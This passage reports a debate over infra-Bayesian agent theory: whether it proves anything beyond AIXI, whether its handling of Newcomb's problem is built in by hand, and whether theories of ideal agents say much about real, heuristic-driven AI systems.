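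He also found few results that are provable for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, and thought newcomers would do well to try the same problems independently before learning the theory. He noted that only two people had worked on the theory for a few years. Another reader objected that the theory's success on Newcomb's problem was built in by hand, since the agent ignores the cases where the prediction is wrong. Kosoy answered that missing mass has the same effect without any special device, and that such problems are meant to test whether an agent can learn to do well when nobody has explained the game.

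The critic's deepest doubt was whether studying ideal agents tells us much about real ones. He granted that it sometimes does. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by reading its neural network, but we can prove that perfect play never falls for the four-move checkmate and guess that the program won't either. He doubted that this kind of reasoning extends to messier abilities, and asked whether a better theory of optimization would have helped British generals predict Napoleon. He expected the first very powerful AI systems to be collections of heuristics, too far from any ideal for the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents to matter. Kosoy hopes that researchers will either build systems on principles they understand or learn enough about present methods to show in what ways they approximate the ideal.
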